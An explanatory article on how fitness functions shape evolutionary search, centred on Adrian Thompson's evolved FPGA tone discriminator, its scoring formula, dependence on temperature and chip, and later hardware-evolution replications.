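# Fitness Functions in Evolutionary Search: How Early and Incomplete Scores Shape What Evolution Finds

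## Evolutionary search and the job of a fitness function

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that solve problems by roughly imitating natural selection. A program scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, varies them to produce new candidates, and repeats. The candidates can be anything a computer can describe and test, such as bit strings, trading strategies, other programs, electronic circuits or robot controllers. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into a score, and it is the main way experimenters steer the search.

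Experimenters mostly write fitness functions with a finished solution in mind. For much of a run, however, no candidate comes close to one, and the program still has to use the same function to choose parents. Those early choices can affect what the search eventually finds.

### The loop of scoring and variation

*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) reviews the genetic algorithm, a widely used form of evolutionary search. Each candidate has a genotype, the string of symbols that encodes it, and a phenotype, the traits or behaviour the string produces. The population is the current group of candidates, and it usually starts as a random sample. In each round, or generation, the program scores every candidate, picks parents with a bias towards high scores, swaps sections of the parents' genotypes (crossover), and makes a few random changes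 to the offspring (mutation). The offspring then replace the old population. Most runs stop after a preset number of generations.

A toy example from Vié and colleagues uses three-bit strings, with 111 as the goal and one point for each 1. The strings 010, 101 and 000 score 1, 2 and 0. Crossover cuts 010 and 101 after the first bit and swaps the tails, which gives 001 and 110. The string 110 has one 1 from each parent, and a mutation then flips its last bit to produce 111.

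Most mutations do not raise the score. Many lower it, and some are neutral, meaning that they change the genotype but not the score. Selection cannot remove neutral mutations, so they can accumulate and move a population to genotypes that a further mutation can improve. Many programs also use elitism, which means copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it is not lost to harmful mutations.

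Researchers often picture evolutionary search as movement across a fitness landscape. Liefooghe and Verel (2026), in *Inventory of the 12 007 Low-Dimensional Pseudo-Boolean Landscapes*, use the formal definition, which has three parts: the set of possible candidates, a rule for which candidates are neighbours, and the fitness function. For bit strings, the usual neighbours are strings that differ in one bit. A local optimum is a candidate that no small change improves, although better candidates exist elsewhere. For example, suppose 00 scores 2, 01 and 10 score 1, and 11 scores 3. Then 00 is a local optimum, and a search that reaches it will stay there if it flips one bit at a time and never accepts a lower score, because both neighbours score lower. A population that still contains 01 and 10 can produce 11 directly by crossover between them, which is one reason why Vié and colleagues stress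 keeping the population diverse.

### Three jobs in one score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example of a fitness function. To evolve a stable gait for a legged robot, researchers can measure how far the robot walks before it falls. This one number serves three separate purposes.

A fitness function that scores walking robots by distance defines success, since a robot that covers a long distance counts as a good walker. It also ranks the robots that cannot walk at all. In the first generation every robot may fall within a second, and one that lurches forward half a metre before it falls will have more offspring than one that briefly balances on the spot, though balance may be a better starting point for a gait. To produce the score, a camera or simulator measures the robot's position on a particular floor over a particular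 length of time. The evaluator is everything that produces the score, including instruments, test inputs, code and formula. Anything the evaluator fails to register has no effect on selection.

A fitness function can define success correctly but rank early failures in an unhelpful order. It can also get both right but rely on faulty measurements. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, in which evolved results surprised the researchers. They sorted these into four groups, including one for fitness functions that rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended and one for cases where evolution exposed and exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware. Because they chose the stories for being interesting, the collection is good evidence that such failures happen in many kinds of systems but poor evidence of how often.

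### What partial credit is worth

The value of ranking failures is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the task is to find one particular string of 20 bits, and the fitness function gives 1 to that string and 0 to every other. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings, so a program that draws strings at random needs 1,048,576 draws on average. Trying each string once would take about half as many. Selection does not help, because all the other strings have the same score.

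Now give one point for each correct bit. A very simple climber can use these points: it holds a single string, flips one randomly chosen bit, and keeps the change unless the score falls. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, analyse this procedure. When *i* bits are still wrong, a random flip hits one of them with probability *i*/20, so the next improvement takes 20/*i* trials on average. If the flip hits a correct bit, the score drops and the climber rejects the change. From a start with 10 bits wrong, the expected total is

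20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1 = 20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 20 × 2.929 ≈ 58.6

or about 59 trials in place of a million. The last wrong bit alone accounts for 20 of them.

The amount of credit for each correct bit doesn't affect this result. Doerr and Doerr point out that the climber behaves identically on every function in which correcting a bit always raises the score. If one bit were worth a thousand points and another a thousandth of a point, the climber would still need about 59 trials.

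In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tried the all-or-nothing task with a genetic algorithm. Their simulated organisms had 20 genes, each of which fixed whether a connection in a small neural network was present, and only one wiring pattern increased fitness. Evolution alone never solved the problem. Crossover made the search harder, because a good organism that mated with an ordinary one would probably lose the pattern. Hinton and Nowlan then allowed a third gene value, "?", which left the connection to random trial and error during the organism's lifetime. An organism whose fixed genes were all correct now had some chance of finding the right pattern, so genotypes near the target gained fitness too. The search succeeded with far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, although that count excludes the many learning trials each organism ran.

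Giving credit for learning made the search possible, but it also rewarded organisms that still had to learn some of their connections. Once only a few "?" genes remained, an organism could nearly always learn the missing connections in a few trials, and Hinton and Nowlan observed very little selective pressure to fix them genetically. The original rule would have counted only a genotype with all 20 connections fixed correctly.

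### How rank selection enlarges small differences

Programs differ in how they convert scores into offspring. Under fitness-proportionate selection, a candidate that scores 0.1 per cent higher than its rivals gets 0.1 per cent more offspring on average. Rank selection sorts the population by score and assigns offspring by rank, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out what this does over time. In the strongest linear version of rank selection, the top candidate gets two offspring on average, the middle one gets one and the bottom one gets none. If the best type of candidate makes up a share *P* of the population, its expected share in the next generation is

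*P* × (2 − *P*)

A single best candidate in a population of *n* takes over in about log₂ *n* + log₂(ln *n*) generations, regardless of how much better it is than the others. For 256 candidates, that is between 10 and 11 generations. If the best candidate leads 255 equal rivals by 0.1 per cent, the equation for fitness-proportionate selection gives roughly 11,000 generations. Both figures describe selection alone, without mutation or crossover.

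Other methods that only compare scores also ignore the size of the gaps between them. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) states that a rank-based algorithm uses only whether one score is below, equal to or above another, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves its behaviour unchanged. Liefooghe and Verel give an example in which the four two-bit strings score 4.0, 1.0, 9.0 and 3.0 under one function and 3.6, 2.9, 3.7 and 3.1 under another. The gaps differ but the order is the same, so a rank-based program that draws the same random numbers will visit the same strings in the same sequence.

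This is useful to an experimenter who doesn't know how many points to give a partial solution. It also means that an accident of measurement can affect selection as much as a real improvement. For example, two circuits might both fail, but one has a slightly unsteady output that happens to earn it a marginally higher score. If that score ranks the circuit first, it receives about twice the average number of offspring. Something close to this happened in the tone-discriminator experiment, which evolved a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and wiring can be reconfigured by loading a string of bits. The experiment started from a constant voltage output.

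Exact ties also need care, because a program that ranks candidates must put equal ones in some order. According to *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection* (2014), how the program orders them considerably affects the algorithm's behavior. Even a fair shuffle lets some candidates reproduce more than others by luck. In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) treat this element of chance, also called genetic drift, as a characteristic of each selection method that directly affects performance.

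Luck of that sort doesn't push evolution in a consistent direction. If a circuit ranked high because of a momentary fluctuation in the instrument, its offspring don't inherit the advantage. But if it ranked high because of a fixed quirk in its wiring, its offspring inherit the quirk and tend to rank high for the same reason, and after a few generations most of the population may carry it.

### When every candidate scores the same

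Rank selection can enlarge a small difference between scores, but it can't favor any candidate if all the scores are equal. The bootstrap problem is the failure of a search to start because every initial candidate scores the same. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) calls it the main cause of failure on complex tasks. When the fitness function rewards only behavior far beyond what the first robots can do, they all get the lowest score, and the fitness landscape around them is flat. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) adds that, without a fitness gradient, the population tends to drift into an uninteresting part of the search space.

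Plateaus are common, at least in theory. Liefooghe and Verel listed every distinct landscape on three-bit strings and found that 92 per cent of the classes had at least one tie in score. That figure covers possible landscapes, so ties may be more or less common in the ones that engineers meet.

The solution is an early signal, meaning a difference in score between candidates that cannot yet do the task. In the 20-bit example, the points for single bits provided this signal at every step. Real tasks seldom come with such a scale, so experimenters usually reward a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended task. For a robot that has to fetch an object, the proxy might be how close it gets to the object. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* reports that additional objectives of this kind can guide the early phases of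 evolution past the bootstrap problem. It also warns that combining several components into one score can introduce new local optima, and recommends keeping the objectives separate.

Proxies carry the more general risk described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Theorists have since divided the law into several formal varieties.

Experiments with evolved circuits, simulated robots, digital organisms and repaired programs all bear on whether an early signal only speeds up the search or also determines which solution it finds. In *Beyond black-box optimization*, Doncieux and Mouret (2014) draw this distinction for evolutionary robotics by dividing the pressures that experimenters add to a search into goal refiners, which change the definition of a good solution, and process helpers, which assist the search. In the slides *evo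 to devo* (2014), Doncieux defines the terms more exactly, saying that a goal refiner changes the optimum of the fitness function by adding requirements, while a process helper does not change the optimum.

That test concerns the best possible score, which a search may never reach. In the 20-bit example, suppose the experimenter tries to help by guessing the target, but gets two bits wrong. Each string now earns a point for every match with the guessed string, and the true target earns a bonus of 100. The target still has the highest score, 118 points, so the points for matches pass the test for a process helper. But the one-bit climber heads for the guessed string, which scores 20 points. Any single flip from there lowers the score by one, and the target is two flips away. If the climber starts with 10 randomly placed mismatches, it reaches the target along the way in only 1 run out of 19.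 In the other 18, it stops at the guessed string after roughly the same 59 trials. A climber that sometimes flipped two bits at once could still escape, because one in every 190 double flips would land on the target. The outcome therefore depends on the kind of variation as well as on the score.

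## The tone discriminator: from a constant voltage to a working circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit that distinguishes a low tone from a high one. The best circuit in his first generation put out the same voltage whichever tone he played. By about generation 4100, the best circuit had no visible faults. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) gives the formula he used to score the circuits and describes two flaws that had spoiled earlier versions of the formula.

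Thompson used intrinsic hardware evolution, in which a program tests every candidate on a physical device instead of in a simulation. A simulation includes only the behaviour that somebody thought to model, and he wanted the search to be able to use any behaviour of the silicon.

### The task and the search

The inputs were square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz (actually 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate). Ideally, the output would go to 5 volts as soon as one tone started and to 0 volts as soon as the other did. Thompson meant this as a first step towards signal processing. He suggested that such a circuit could decode binary data sent over a telephone line as changes in frequency.

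A circuit with a clock can do this task easily by counting the ticks in each cycle of the input. Thompson supplied no clock and allowed no components outside the chip, such as a resistor and capacitor, that could have worked as a timer. The circuit had only logic cells, each of which a signal crosses in less than 5 nanoseconds. A cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson reports that many people thought the task couldn't be done.

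The experiment used a 10-by-10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with a 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each cell can exchange signals with its four neighbours and computes a simple logical function of what it receives. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set the functions and wiring of all 100 cells. There are about 10⁵⁴² such strings, and none could damage the chip, so the program could load any of them without checking it first.

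The search used a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 50 strings, which were random at the start. Each generation, the program kept the best circuit (elitism) and bred the other 49 using linear rank selection at its maximum strength. Crossover occurred with probability 0.7, and mutation flipped 2.7 of the 1,800 bits on average. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits required about two weeks of testing. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

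### What the score measured

Before each test the program reset the chip and loaded the candidate's bits. A tone generator then played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in an order that changed every time. During each tone an analogue integrator added up the voltage at the output pin, which gave one reading per tone, proportional to the average voltage. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

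with *k*₁ = 1/30730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30527.973.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not which term is larger. A circuit that holds 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other scores about 1. The factor of 1/10 scales every score equally, so it does not change the ranking used for selection.

Because the tones came in random order, a circuit could not score well by switching its output halfway through the test without responding to the input, as it could have if all the low tones had come first. The tones also followed one another without a gap, so a circuit that was slow to switch lost part of its score.

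### Averages in place of logic levels

Digital designers treat any voltage above a threshold as a 1 and any voltage below it as a 0. Thompson had tried scoring circuits by checking only which side of the threshold the output was on, and those experiments failed. He concluded that the evaluator has to allow a path of very small improvements.

Suppose a circuit puts out 5.0 volts during the low tone and 4.6 volts during the high one. With a threshold of 2.5 volts, both outputs count as 1 and the circuit scores zero. The averaged voltage gives it 8 per cent of the full score. A second circuit with outputs of 5.0 and 4.7 volts gets 6 per cent, so the program can rank the two even though a digital engineer would call both useless. Under the threshold rule, they tie at zero with almost every other circuit in a random population, and the search faces the bootstrap problem.

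Thompson mentions the failed attempts in one sentence, without saying how many runs there were or describing the other settings. This is weak evidence that the threshold alone caused the failures, although the explanation fits how selection works.

Averaging the voltage changes how failed circuits rank but not what counts as success. Only a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other can earn the full score, so in Doncieux and Mouret's terms the averaged voltage is a process helper. A circuit that outputs 5 volts for 80 per cent of a tone and 0 volts for the rest gets the same reading as one that holds a steady 4 volts, even though only the first output looks digital.

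### A correction for circuits that copy the input

The second flaw involved circuits that copy their input to their output, the simplest thing a circuit can do with a signal. A square wave is high for half of each cycle at any frequency, so such a circuit should average 2.5 volts for both tones and score zero. In practice, the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two. When Thompson set both constants to 1, this small error turned the copying circuits into what he calls an "inescapable local optimum". He then measured the error and chose *k*₁ and *k*₂ to cancel it.

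The published constants show how small the error was. For the two terms to cancel, a copying circuit must have averaged a reading of 30,730.746 at 1 kHz and 30,527.973 at 10 kHz:

30730.746 / 30527.973 ≈ 1.0066

The reading was therefore about 0.66 per cent higher for the low tone. As a share of the full score the error was smaller still. If the square wave is symmetric, a steady 5-volt output reads about twice as much as a copy of the input, and the unearned credit comes to

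(30730.746 − 30527.973) / (2 × 30730.746) ≈ 0.0033

or a third of one per cent of what a perfect circuit would earn. This calculation is not in Thompson's paper, and it depends on the assumption of symmetry.

Because rank selection ignores the size of a lead, even this little credit could delay the search. Copying is easy to find because it needs only an unbroken route from the input pin to the output pin. A mutation that cuts the route usually leaves a steady output, which scored zero when the constants were equal, and a mutation elsewhere usually changes nothing. An offspring could rank higher only if, in a single step, its responses to the two tones came to differ by more than the integrator's error. Thompson doesn't state this mechanism explicitly, but it follows from his selection rule.

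The fitness function matched the goal here, because no copying circuit could have come near the maximum score. The fault was in the measuring instrument, and it mattered only because the population contained nothing better than the copying circuits.

### Either tone could be the high one

The vertical bars in the formula allow either output polarity, so a circuit that goes high for 1 kHz and low for 10 kHz scores the same as one that does the reverse. Thompson did this on purpose, reasoning that a solution is easier to find when more solutions are acceptable. Anyone who needed the opposite polarity could add an inverter afterwards.

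Unspecified details in fitness functions are often oversights, but here the experimenter knew that the function did not specify the circuit's polarity and did not care which polarity evolved. The best circuit changed polarity about two-thirds of the way to the final solution.

### From generation 0 to generation 4100

Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the output pin and photographed the behaviour of the best circuit as the run went on. The table is based on his account.

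| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts | Constant 5 volts |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part |
| 650 | High, with a trace of the input and occasional low pulses | Mainly a copy of the input |
| 1100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts | Still not steady |
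| 1400 | Mostly high, with irregular waveforms | Mostly low, with irregular waveforms |
| 2800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3500 | Low | High |
| 4100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

The best circuit at generation 220 was still basically copying its input, despite the correction. Thompson's constants removed the reward for copying, but nothing in the score penalised it, and the copying circuits turned out to be a useful stage on the way to a working one. A plain copy scored zero, so unless the leading circuit was lucky, it must have responded slightly differently to the two tones. The ripple in its output is the obvious candidate for that difference, though Thompson doesn't say why the circuit ranked first. The ripple was faster than the chip's cells can switch between logic levels, so the output wavered around a voltage slightly below the normal high level. The old threshold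 test would have counted that output as an ordinary 1.

By generation 650 the circuit had stopped copying one tone but still copied the other, which was a large gain. A circuit that held a steady 5 volts for the low tone and averaged 2.5 volts for the high tone would produce half the largest possible difference, and so earn half the full score. The best circuit at generation 1100 came close to this.

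By generation 1400 the output was less neat: it was only mostly high for the low tone (1 kHz), and it had strange waveforms at both tones. A messy circuit can still outscore a neat one because the formula compares only average outputs. For example, a circuit whose output is high for 85 per cent of the low tone and 20 per cent of the high tone (10 kHz) gets 65 per cent of the full score. A circuit that is perfect at 1 kHz but copies the 10 kHz input gets only half, so the score could not pass half until the output at 10 kHz changed.

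Thompson writes that a digital designer would find the waveforms of generation 2550 absurd. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly. In normal use its output stays at one of two levels, and designers follow wiring rules to keep it there. The random strings and their descendants followed no such rules. Cells fed back into one another and produced intermediate voltages, and any of these that pushed the integrator's two averages apart raised the fitness score.

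The polarity reversed between generations 2550 and 2800. The change is unlikely to have been gradual, because the circuit would have had to pass through a stage where both tones gave the same average output, and its score there would have been close to zero. A single mutation that inverted the signal near the output pin would avoid this stage, as would the spread of a second line of circuits that already had the opposite polarity. Thompson's graphs point to unusual changes in the population around generation 2660, but he doesn't connect them with the reversal.

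Most of the remaining progress came from removing glitches. Rare spikes, too infrequent to appear in the photograph, remained at generation 3500 and disappeared at around generation 4100. Removing a glitch that takes up 1 per cent of one tone adds only about 1 per cent to the score, but under rank selection that was enough to put a circuit first if the measurement could detect it. Another thousand generations brought no visible change. The finished circuit produced the behaviour that the score rewarded under the test conditions, but it also relied on the chip's temperature and on cells with no wired route to the output, neither of which the score accounted for.

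### What the first generation earned credit for

*Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), a long article in *New Scientist*, brought the experiment to a wider public. Its outline of the later generations agrees with Thompson's, but its explanation of the beginning does not. Davidson writes that the algorithm looked for some characteristic that might prove useful later, which at first was only a sign that a circuit's output was "not completely random".

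The formula compares two average voltages. It does not measure randomness or estimate what might be useful later. Thompson reports that the leader of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, that it scored slightly above zero only because of noise, and that no circuit in that population showed any ability at the task. Davidson's next sentence also describes this constant output, and perhaps the idea came from there, since a constant output is not random. But the circuit did not lead because its output was steady. If anything, an output that wanders at random will tend to beat a perfectly steady one, because the vertical bars turn every accidental difference between the two averages into a positive score. Thompson's colleague Paul Layzell later encountered a stronger form of this effect in an oscillator experiment that rewarded noisy output.

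The published constants suggest that noise may not have been the full explanation either. To cancel the credit for copying, Thompson had to weight the 10 kHz readings slightly more heavily than the 1 kHz ones. A constant 5-volt output gives the same reading for both tones and should score zero, but the unequal weights leave a difference. If the integrator's reading rises in proportion to the voltage, the difference is about 0.66 per cent of the full score, or twice the credit that the correction removed from copying circuits. A constant 0-volt output scores zero. No choice of constants could have removed both errors, because a constant 5-volt output scores zero only when *k*₁ and *k*₂ are equal and a copying circuit scores zero only when they differ.

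Thompson mentions only noise, and the real instrument may have behaved differently from this calculation. If the calculation holds, the first leader's offspring could inherit part of its advantage, unlike a lucky measurement. Either way, its score did not reflect any ability to tell the tones apart. By generation 220, the population had evolved past constant outputs.

### A population of near-copies

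Thompson found that the population of 50 circuits had converged into a single genetic "species" before fitness began to rise. He tracked the mean Hamming distance across all pairs in the population. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ, and for two random strings of 1,800 bits it averages 900.

According to the conventional view of genetic algorithms, the search should have ended here. Crossover between near-identical parents produces near-identical offspring, which is one reason Vié and colleagues stress diversity. But Inman Harvey, another Sussex researcher, had argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and SAGA* that a population evolving step by step towards harder behaviour will necessarily be converged, with its genotypes gathered around a hill in the fitness landscape. Thompson set his mutation rate using Harvey's framework for such searches, Species Adaptation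 Genetic Algorithms (SAGA), and a little experimentation.

Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, analysed the route the population took in the tone experiment. They found that the population stayed highly converged, meaning that its genotypes remained similar to one another, but still travelled a long way through the space of possible genotypes.

They suggest neutral mutation as the explanation. Many of the 1,800 bits configured cells that did not affect the output at the time, so mutations could build up there without changing the circuit's behaviour. If a later mutation connected one of these cells to the working part of the circuit, all the stored changes would take effect together, and a few of the resulting circuits might be better. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that share the same behaviour and connect to one another through single mutations.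 Biology has many examples. Raman and Wagner (2010), in *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, cite protein structures, because a huge number of amino acid sequences can produce the same structure.

Unused bits also protect the working ones. With an average of 2.7 flips per string, only about 7 per cent of offspring would escape mutation. If, for illustration, two-thirds of the bits were neutral, the bits that mattered would receive 0.9 flips on average, and about 41 per cent of offspring would inherit the working part intact. A population could then explore at this mutation rate without constantly losing what already worked.

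Harvey and Thompson say only that neutral networks may be crucial, and the failed attempts with equal constants are a reason for caution. A circuit that copies its input needs few cells, so most of its bits must have been free to drift, yet those populations stayed stuck. Drift can bring a population next to a better circuit, but that circuit still has to score higher than the ones already there.

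This result comes from one run. Thompson does not report how other random populations fared under the same formula, or what happened when he changed one design choice and kept the rest. The run shows that this score could lead from a random population to a working circuit, but not how often it would. It also doesn't show how much the early generations mattered. The population had settled on one family of genotypes when the scores carried almost no information about tones, and every later improvement was a variation on that family. A second run might have converged on a different family and produced a different circuit, or no working circuit.

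## What the tone discriminator's score left open: temperature, chip and wiring

Thompson calculated the score only from the average output voltage during each tone. The formula had no term for how a circuit produced those voltages, which part of the chip it occupied or how warm the laboratory was. The performance of the best circuit in generation 5000 depended on all three.

### Which cells mattered

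To find out which of the 100 cells the circuit was using, Thompson first traced every route of wires and logic functions that led to the output pin. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a route. He then looked for cells that he could switch off by clamping them, which means holding the output of a cell's logic function at a constant 0 or 1. A program clamped a randomly chosen cell to a random value and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. If not, it left the clamp in place and tried another.

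These tests ran longer than those used during evolution because noise would otherwise have hidden small losses in performance. Clamping some cells in the top-left corner one at a time still had too little effect for the program to detect, although clamping all of them together visibly harmed performance. For those cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

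He was left with a working core of 32 cells. Some of them had not appeared in his tracing because no connected path ran from them to the output. Clamping one such cell, in the top-left corner, caused occasional stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the logic function of another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit, even though none of the cell's neighbours used that function's result. Two active signals did pass through this cell on their way elsewhere.

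The score didn't reward a small circuit either. Thompson suggests that mutation may have kept the core small, since a circuit with fewer critical cells passes on its behaviour more reliably.

### What the unconnected cells did

Thompson first guessed that the unconnected cells affected their immediate neighbours through either the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He and Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in more detail.

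They found that the feedback loops that could sustain activity in the circuit shut down within about 20 nanoseconds whenever the input goes high. The circuit then stays still until the input falls, which takes about 50 microseconds for the high tone and 500 microseconds for the low one. The output settles at the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. The chip therefore keeps some trace of how long the input was high, although power consumption, internal signals and a purpose-built detector for very short pulses all showed no activity during that time.

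Neither a digital simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour. The best guess was that an unidentified parasitic capacitance (an unintended ability of the chip's structure to store charge) slowly charged or discharged while the input was high, but Thompson and Layzell could not confirm this.

They understood the next stage much better. After the input falls, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the length of the preceding pulse, and the other parts turn differences in the oscillation into a steady output. This works only if signals between the parts arrive at the right times. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. This supports Thompson's idea of a very local interaction and shows that the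 cells affect the timing of nearby signals. It does not settle whether the influence travels through the supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit had some useful properties that the score did not specify. Each candidate was tested for only five seconds, so evolution could have produced a circuit that failed after an hour. This is unlikely, according to the analysis, because every high half-cycle of the input returns the circuit to the same fixed state. The circuit also responds correctly to a single pulse, although the evaluator played only half-second tones.

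### Limits of temperature and position

During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C the circuit had a comfortable margin. Its output was a steady 5 volts for inputs above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for inputs below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies the output pulsed, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell.

Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The switching range rose and fell in frequency with the temperature. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts briefly, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the population had been exposed to.

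Some drift was to be expected because Thompson had supplied no clock. The circuit could measure time only by the natural behaviour of its components, and resistance, capacitance and signal delays all change with temperature.

Thompson also loaded the whole final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations a circuit worked perfectly. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit again got worse, but another one performed perfectly.

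The best circuit had therefore adapted to one patch of silicon, but the population still held variants that suited another. Adapting to the other patch was a much smaller task than the original search, which took about 4,100 generations to remove the last glitches. Still, a manufacturer could not copy the winning string onto other chips and expect the same performance.

### Scoring each circuit under many conditions

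Thompson planned to remedy this by changing the evaluator. It would test every candidate on about ten chips of the same type, taken from separate production batches to make them differ as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltage would vary across its permitted range. Each candidate's score would reflect how well it performed under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the extra tests would take no extra time. Thompson did not think success was certain, since no set of tests could cover every combination.

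The experimenter must also choose how to combine the ten results. Suppose one circuit works perfectly on nine chips and fails completely on the tenth, while another scores 88 per cent on all ten. An average gives the first circuit 90 per cent and ranks it higher. To favour robustness, the experimenter could instead score each circuit by its worst chip, which reverses the order. But this rule also gives zero to any early circuit that shows some ability on nine chips and none on the tenth, so it can bring back the bootstrap problem.

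Thompson later created a controlled test environment of this kind, the Evolvatron. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes it and summarises the conclusion of *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) that the conditions during evolution are critical to whether the final circuit keeps working. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) then made robustness an explicit goal. The task was again to tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz, according to slides by Silva and Floriano titled *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*.

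### The order of the tests

Most engineers would think to vary the temperature, but the order of the test inputs is easier to overlook and can matter just as much. Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel, in *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, evolved logic gates on a chip of programmable transistors. A NOR gate, for example, should give a high output only when both inputs are low, whatever the earlier inputs were.

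The evaluator applied 512 pairs of voltages to each candidate. It held one input at each of eight levels in turn and, at each level, gave the other input 64 different values. Langeheine and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

| Presentation during evolution | Average result for evolved NOR circuits |
|---|---|
| The changing input always sweeps upwards | Low error only under the same upward sweep |
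| The changing input takes random values | Lower error when the same input changes as during evolution |
| Random values, and the two inputs swap roles at random | Nearly the same error in every retest |

Each method had 30 runs per type of gate. The retests varied one input or the other, using upward sweeps, downward sweeps and random values, on both the original chip and a second one.

Most of the NOR circuits evolved with upward sweeps were useless under other conditions. Langeheine and colleagues concluded that these circuits must have used information in the order of the tests. They did not identify the mechanism, but a circuit could have earned credit by dropping its output after a fixed delay. An upward sweep always starts with low voltages, so while the other input is low, the correct NOR output starts high and later drops. Thompson had prevented a similar shortcut by shuffling his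 tones.

A narrow test did not always produce a circuit that worked only under that test. The best NAND gate, judged by its worst result across all the tests, came from one of the upward-sweep runs. Sweeping upward allowed circuits to rely on that order but did not force them to.

The best NOR, NAND, AND and OR gates also worked on the second chip, although each had evolved on only one. So evolving a circuit on a single chip does not always tie it to that chip. These gates did not have to measure time, which may be why they transferred more easily than the tone discriminator.

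### Repeating the work on modern chips

Research on Thompson's kind of circuit stalled when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which had a public configuration format. Manufacturers kept the formats of later FPGAs secret. Engineers eventually worked out the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and Whitley and colleagues used that chip to evolve circuits directly on hardware again.

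Most random circuits on the iCE40 scored zero, often because nothing connected to the output pin. So the experimenters drew random circuits until one scored above zero, which usually took a few dozen tries, and built the first population from it.

Unlike Thompson's formula, their first fitness function rewarded variation in the output for its own sake. A microcontroller took 500 samples of the output voltage, and the score was the average difference between each sample and the next, so a steady output scored zero at any voltage. Over 100 generations, the outputs of a population of 50 went from barely moving to swinging widely, and much of the gain came in a few sudden jumps.

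The next task was to produce a set number of pulses per second. If *f* is the target and *n* is the number of pulses counted in one second, the score was

1 / |*f* − *n*|

A circuit that misses by 1,000 pulses scores 0.001, one that misses by four scores 0.25, and one that misses by a single pulse scores 1. The best circuit took 70 generations to reach 0.25 and only five more to reach 1.

The winner held a high voltage interrupted by irregular dips, and its count varied by as much as 100 pulses per second. The score depended only on the number of pulses, not their spacing. Whitley and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the instability, including the steepness of the scoring formula and the short counting time. Steepness is a doubtful explanation because they used tournament selection, in which the size of the gaps between scores normally doesn't matter. The one-second count is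 a more likely cause, since an unsteady circuit could hit the target by chance during that second.

The circuit also depended heavily on the individual chip and its temperature. On two other chips of the same model it produced no output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it warmed up. Even a simple hand-designed oscillator varied from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across four chips in the same room, a spread of about 6 per cent.

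The open-source toolchain *BitstreamEvolution* offers both of these scores, variation and pulse count. It also has a combined score that rewards variation together with closeness to the trigger voltage, which the output has to cross before the microcontroller counts a pulse. This can give a circuit credit before it produces any pulses. Another option keeps randomising the first population until some variation or some pulses appear.

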